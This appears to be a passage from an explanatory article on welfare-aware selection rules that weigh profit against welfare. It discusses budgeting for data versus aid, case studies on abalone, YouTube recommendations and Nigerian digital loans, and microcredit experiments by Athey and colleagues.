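Another useful check is to add up the true scores of the held-out people selected at each α. If the predicted scores are calibrated, total welfare cannot fall as α rises. If it falls by more than chance would explain, the predicted scores need recalibrating.

### Paying for better data or for more aid

Better data can move the frontier beyond what recalibrating the existing predictions can achieve. In the correlated case, halving the standard deviation of the welfare error from 2 to 1 would raise the highest achievable welfare per applicant by 29%, from 0.230 to 0.297. Recalibrating the original scores also raised welfare by 29% over selecting on ŵ alone, from 0.178 to 0.230. If the welfare score is an average of independent measurements, halving its error takes four times as many measurements, so recalibration is probably the cheaper first step.

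In her dissertation, Rolf considers an aid programme that could spend part of its budget on data. Better predictions would let it target aid more precisely, but it would have less aid to give. She says the right split of the budget depends on what different kinds of data cost and how much they improve the system.

In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo (2023) found that serving more people raises welfare far more than improving prediction when resources are very scarce and the model already explains even a small part of the variation in outcomes. His models assume that a large share of the population would benefit from being served, which is reasonable for many kinds of aid but less so for high-interest loans.

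Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, turned the comparison into a spending rule. They divide the gain from serving slightly more people by the gain from slightly improving prediction, and call the result the prediction-access ratio. A programme should serve more people if that ratio exceeds the cost of the extra places divided by the cost of the better predictions. For example, if the extra places would find three times as many of the worst-off people as the better model would, the programme should pay for the places unless they cost more than three times as much.

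In their model, improving predictions matters most when the predictor explains almost none of the variation in outcomes or nearly all of it. Most current systems explain about 20%, and in that range, expanding the capacity to serve people usually helps more than improving predictions, before considering costs. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern, although they don't fit the model's assumptions.

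These results apply to programmes with too few places. A lender using Rolf and colleagues' basic rule already accepts everyone whose predicted combined score is at least 0, so it would gain nothing from extra places but might gain a lot from better predictions.

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, come closest to answering Rolf's question with real data. They simulated a cash-transfer programme using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Estimating a household's poverty with a short survey cost $13, and a transfer cost $100, both adjusted for local prices. The programme could survey more households or pay more of them.

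When the researchers measured success by the number of poor households reached, a typical programme, with survey data on 20% of households and transfers to 5%, had about the right balance between data collection and transfers. As its budget grew, it should have expanded both together. When they instead used a welfare measure under which a small transfer does eight times as much good for a household with half the consumption, the same programme had too little data, and a new one should have spent much of its initial budget on surveys. Finding the very poorest households takes finer distinctions than finding any household below the poverty line, so a programme needs to choose its welfare measure before setting its data budget.

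## What the method achieved on fish, videos and loans

Four studies give some idea of how the method works on real data. The two in the 2020 paper, on abalone and YouTube videos, use stand-ins for welfare. The other two concern small loans that lenders approved partly at random. Random approval lets researchers estimate a loan's treatment effect, the difference it makes to the borrower. The welfare score w should measure this effect.

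### Stand-ins for welfare

Rolf and colleagues tested the plug-in rule on measurements of 4,177 abalone from Tasmania. An animal's profit score is the value of its meat, at 0.25 per gram, plus that of its shell, at 0.32 per square centimetre. Its welfare score rises with its age, which they take to be the number of rings in its shell plus 1.5. Older animals tend to be larger, so the two scores have a correlation of 0.56 and the two aims often lead to the same choices.

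The profit formula includes revenue but no costs, which would make every animal worth keeping. But the average profit score in the appendix is zero, so the researchers apparently subtracted the mean. If they did, a crew that cares only about profit would throw back every animal of below-average value.

The researchers predicted both scores from each animal's sex, length, diameter, height and whole weight. They used both ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients to avoid fitting noise, and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They trained the models on up to 3,341 animals and tested the resulting rules on the remaining fifth, whose true scores they knew.

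A training set of 33 animals still gave a useful frontier. With 16 animals, giving welfare any weight lowered total welfare. The correlation between the scores probably explains this, as it did in the simulations. Selecting on predicted profit already favours older animals, and adding a very noisy prediction of age weakens that preference.

Rolf and her coauthors also trained models on length alone and on weight alone. The models with smaller prediction errors generally gave better frontiers, and this held across five splits of the data. A decision-maker can therefore use held-out error to choose between models.

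Welfare was usually much harder to predict than profit. In the fishing example this is unsurprising, because the value of the shell depends on its length and diameter, and the full models had both as inputs. A lender has no comparable inputs for predicting repayment, so it shouldn't expect 33 past borrowers to be enough. Rolf and colleagues call their fishing example highly simplified and use it mainly to demonstrate the method.

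Their second study used 39,817 videos that YouTube's algorithm had recommended. The quality score was based on the probability that a video was conspiratorial, as estimated by a model that Marc Faddoul and two colleagues built. The profit score was log((1 + views)/100,000), which is negative for videos with fewer than about 100,000 views.

Starting from the rule that maximises engagement, YouTube could have given up 0.1% of engagement to raise average quality by 1.1%. At α = 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3% would have meant losing 5.2% of engagement, which is about 190 times less quality gained for each per cent of engagement lost.

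"Engagement" here is a sum of logarithms, so it understates the loss of views when the platform drops very popular videos. Dropping a video with ten million views lowers engagement only twice as much as dropping one with a million, although the platform loses ten times as many views. If YouTube's revenue is roughly proportional to views, and some conspiracy videos are very popular, improving quality could reduce revenue much more than these figures suggest.

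The YouTube frontier also adds up predicted quality, whereas the abalone frontier adds up true scores. The researchers checked it on 541 hand-labelled videos, 251 labelled as conspiracy videos and 290 as not. The rules did somewhat better on these videos than predicted, and the curves had similar shapes. But the quality model was trained on these same videos, and the researchers call the check "likely optimistic". The labelled videos also tend to have very high or very low predicted quality, so the check provides little evidence about borderline cases.

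Nobody tested the rule on live users. A video's past views partly reflect how often YouTube recommended it. If YouTube stopped recommending a popular conspiracy video, its viewers might watch something else or leave the site, and the loss in engagement depends on which they do. The effect on welfare is just as uncertain. A recommendation may do a lot of harm to someone who wouldn't otherwise have found the video and none to someone who would have, but the quality score is the same for both.

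### Welfare as a treatment effect

Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, directly measured the effect of loans on borrowers. They worked with a Nigerian company that lends through a smartphone app, typically for 28 days at 15% to 22% interest a month. Their experiment covered 46,937 people who installed the app between August 2019 and February 2020. The company approved half of them whatever their credit score, unless the application looked fraudulent. It approved the other half only if their score was above its usual threshold.

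About three months later, the researchers surveyed people from both groups by phone. Their main analysis covers 1,618 applicants. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users in Nigeria*, 984 of them had automatic approval and 634 went through the standard process.

Among applicants below the threshold, automatic approval raised subjective wellbeing by 0.281 standard deviations. The wellbeing index gives equal weight to a life-satisfaction question and a nine-question depression test, and most of the improvement came from the depression test. The company also varied the size of the first loan at random, from about $3 to $35, and larger offers had no clear effect on wellbeing.

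The experiment found no significant effect on income, spending, the ability to cope with shocks or women's economic empowerment, and the researchers could rule out large effects in either direction. *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports the same findings. The choice of welfare measure therefore matters a great deal here, because a lender that used income would have no clear evidence that its loans help anyone.

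The wellbeing effect is surprisingly large, given that automatic approval increased borrowing from the company by only about $30 per applicant below the threshold. Björkegren and colleagues compare it with the effect of cash transfers, which give people far more money and improve mental health by an average of 0.105 standard deviations.

When the survey took place, borrowers had also not yet repaid 46% of the credit they had received, so some of the measured effect may come from having money they did not yet have to repay. The long-run effect could be smaller or show up elsewhere. In Kenya, Prashant Bharadwaj and colleagues studied people who had held digital credit accounts for at least 18 months and found that access to loans helped households cope with shocks.

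The sample is another reason for caution. The 1,618 people are about 3% of those in the experiment, and all of them chose to answer a text message inviting them to take part. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in response rates between the two groups and between weeks of enrolment. But loans may affect people who answer such messages differently from people who don't, and the weighting does not correct for that.

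### From one credit score to two

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023), a paper for a machine learning workshop in Kigali, applied the rule of Rolf and colleagues to this experiment. It defined profit as the amount a customer repaid minus the amount borrowed, leaving out the company's fixed costs. The welfare score was the estimated effect of approval on the wellbeing index.

They estimated both scores with generalized random forests, which can estimate treatment effects as well as averages. For the welfare score, the method in effect takes applicants with similar credit scores and compares the wellbeing of those who were approved with that of those who were not. Predicted profit rose with the credit score, while the statistically significant welfare gains were concentrated among applicants with low credit scores, so the two aims conflicted, unlike in the abalone study.

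The credit score was the only input to both models, so two applicants with the same score get the same predicted profit and the same predicted welfare. The rule can therefore only choose which ranges of scores to approve, and at a small α this mostly means lowering the cut-off. It cannot pick out the applicants with a given score who would benefit most. Those might be the unemployed applicants, who seemed to gain more than employed ones in the original experiment, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance and the difference was not statistically significant.

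A more serious problem concerns applicants above the company's threshold, who could get a loan in either half of the experiment. This left almost no comparison group without access to credit. Automatic approval increased borrowing by 11,657 naira (about $30) below the threshold, but by a statistically insignificant 1,227 naira above it. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about lending to people the company would normally refuse, but very little about lending to its usual customers.

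A lender should therefore trust some parts of the frontier more than others. At α = 0.1, the rule mainly adds unprofitable applicants with low credit scores, for whom the experiment found a benefit. At α = 0.5, it also refuses many profitable applicants because their predicted welfare gain is low or negative. A lender would need better evidence before turning those people away. The finding that average welfare is negative under the profit-maximising rule has the same weakness, because that rule mostly approves people with high scores.

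### Predicted and realised gains

The lender could raise customer welfare by 11% if it gave up 0.1% of its profit, or by about 61% if it gave up 1%. Moving from α = 0.1 to α = 0.5 would lower profit by 27% and raise welfare by almost 300%.

Percentages like these are misleading when the starting value is close to zero. A 0.01 rise in average welfare is a 5% gain if the starting value is 0.20, but a 100% gain if it is 0.01. The percentage is undefined if the starting value is zero. If it is −0.02, a "50% gain" only halves the harm, and customers would still be better off if the lender lent to nobody.

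It is unclear which starting value the 11% refers to. It could be average welfare under the profit-maximising rule, which is negative and would stay negative after a 61% gain. It could also be average welfare at α = 0.1, which is positive but can hardly be more than 0.1, because it almost quadruples by α = 0.5 and the welfare axis in the plot of the frontier runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. Either way, an 11% gain is about 0.01 or less on that axis.

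The researchers also calculated these gains by adding up the predicted scores of the people each rule would approve, and did not measure what happened to those people. The predicted gain can be much larger than the actual gain because the rule favours people whose predictions are too high. Suppose a loan has no effect on anyone, but a model predicts an effect of +0.2 for half the applicants and −0.2 for the other half. A lender that approves the first half would report a predicted gain of 0.2 per borrower, although the actual gain is zero. Calibrated scores would prevent this, but calibration is hard to check with a small experiment.

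The small loss of profit for the first predicted welfare gains is weak evidence that those gains are real. As α rises from zero, the first people the rule adds or drops are those with profit scores close to zero, so changing the decision about them barely affects profit. If there are many such people, the frontier will show large predicted gains for a tiny loss of profit, even if the welfare scores are random numbers. Both the YouTube and the Nigerian headline figures come from this part of the frontier, so checking whether the gains are real requires testing the welfare predictions themselves.

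A lender can do this by setting aside part of an experiment before training its models. Among the set-aside applicants whom the rule would select, it then compares the average wellbeing of those who were randomly approved with that of those who weren't. Multiplying the difference by the share of applicants the rule would select gives an estimate of U_W(π), the rule's total welfare per applicant.

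The estimate needs a lot of data. With 400 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07. That is small enough to detect an average effect of 0.281, but not to choose between two similar values of α. The test also works only where approval was random, so the Nigerian experiment could not answer the question for applicants above the threshold.

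A trial of the rule itself would also capture changes in who applies and how they repay, but none of the four studies includes one.

### When profit is easier to predict than welfare

Researchers have more data on microcredit, which offers larger loans than the Nigerian app. In *Profits and Social Impacts*, Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026) used experiments in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia in which lenders approved some applicants at random. They asked how much more the lenders could have earned by using machine learning to choose borrowers, and how this would have affected access to credit and borrowers' incomes.

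Two of the three lenders could have raised their average profit margin by lending only to the third of applicants with the highest predicted profit. The gains would have been 7.4 percentage points in South Africa and 8.6 in the Philippines, according to Altiorem's *Profits and social impacts*, a summary of the study. In Bosnia, where the experiment covered poorer people whom lenders usually consider too risky, the models could not reliably predict who would be profitable.

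The more profitable rules would have excluded more women and more lower-income households. To see what it would cost to avoid some of this, Athey and colleagues divided applicants into five income groups and chose the most profitable people within each. This kept the income mix roughly the same but cut the gain in profit by about half. The loss varied by country. According to Altiorem, the gain fell by about half in South Africa, to 3.6 points, and by about a third in the Philippines, to 5.5 points.

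Like demographic parity, the income-group rule determines who gets access to loans regardless of how much each person benefits. Exclusion hurts poorer applicants only if the loans would have helped them, and the experiments could not establish this. Altiorem reports that the profit-maximising rule changed borrowers' income by an estimated +18% in South Africa and +47% in the Philippines, with standard errors of 31% and 37%, giving 95% confidence intervals of roughly −43% to +79% and −26% to +120%. For an 18% estimate to be statistically significant, the South African experiment would have to be about eleven times as large.

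A treatment effect can therefore be much harder to estimate than a stand-in. The abalone researchers could read an animal's age from its shell, and a lender sees whether each borrower repays, but nobody observes a loan's effect directly. So lenders' predictions of profit may well improve faster than their predictions of welfare.

That would limit what the combined score can do for poorer applicants. If a lender knows that its loans help people on average but cannot tell who benefits more, it has to give everyone the same predicted welfare score. Raising α then lowers the profit cut-off equally for all applicants, so the lender approves more people but still ranks them by profit alone. If poorer applicants are less profitable, they are still approved last. A rule that reserves loans for each income group would reach more of them, at a cost in profit that the lender can estimate from its repayment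 records.
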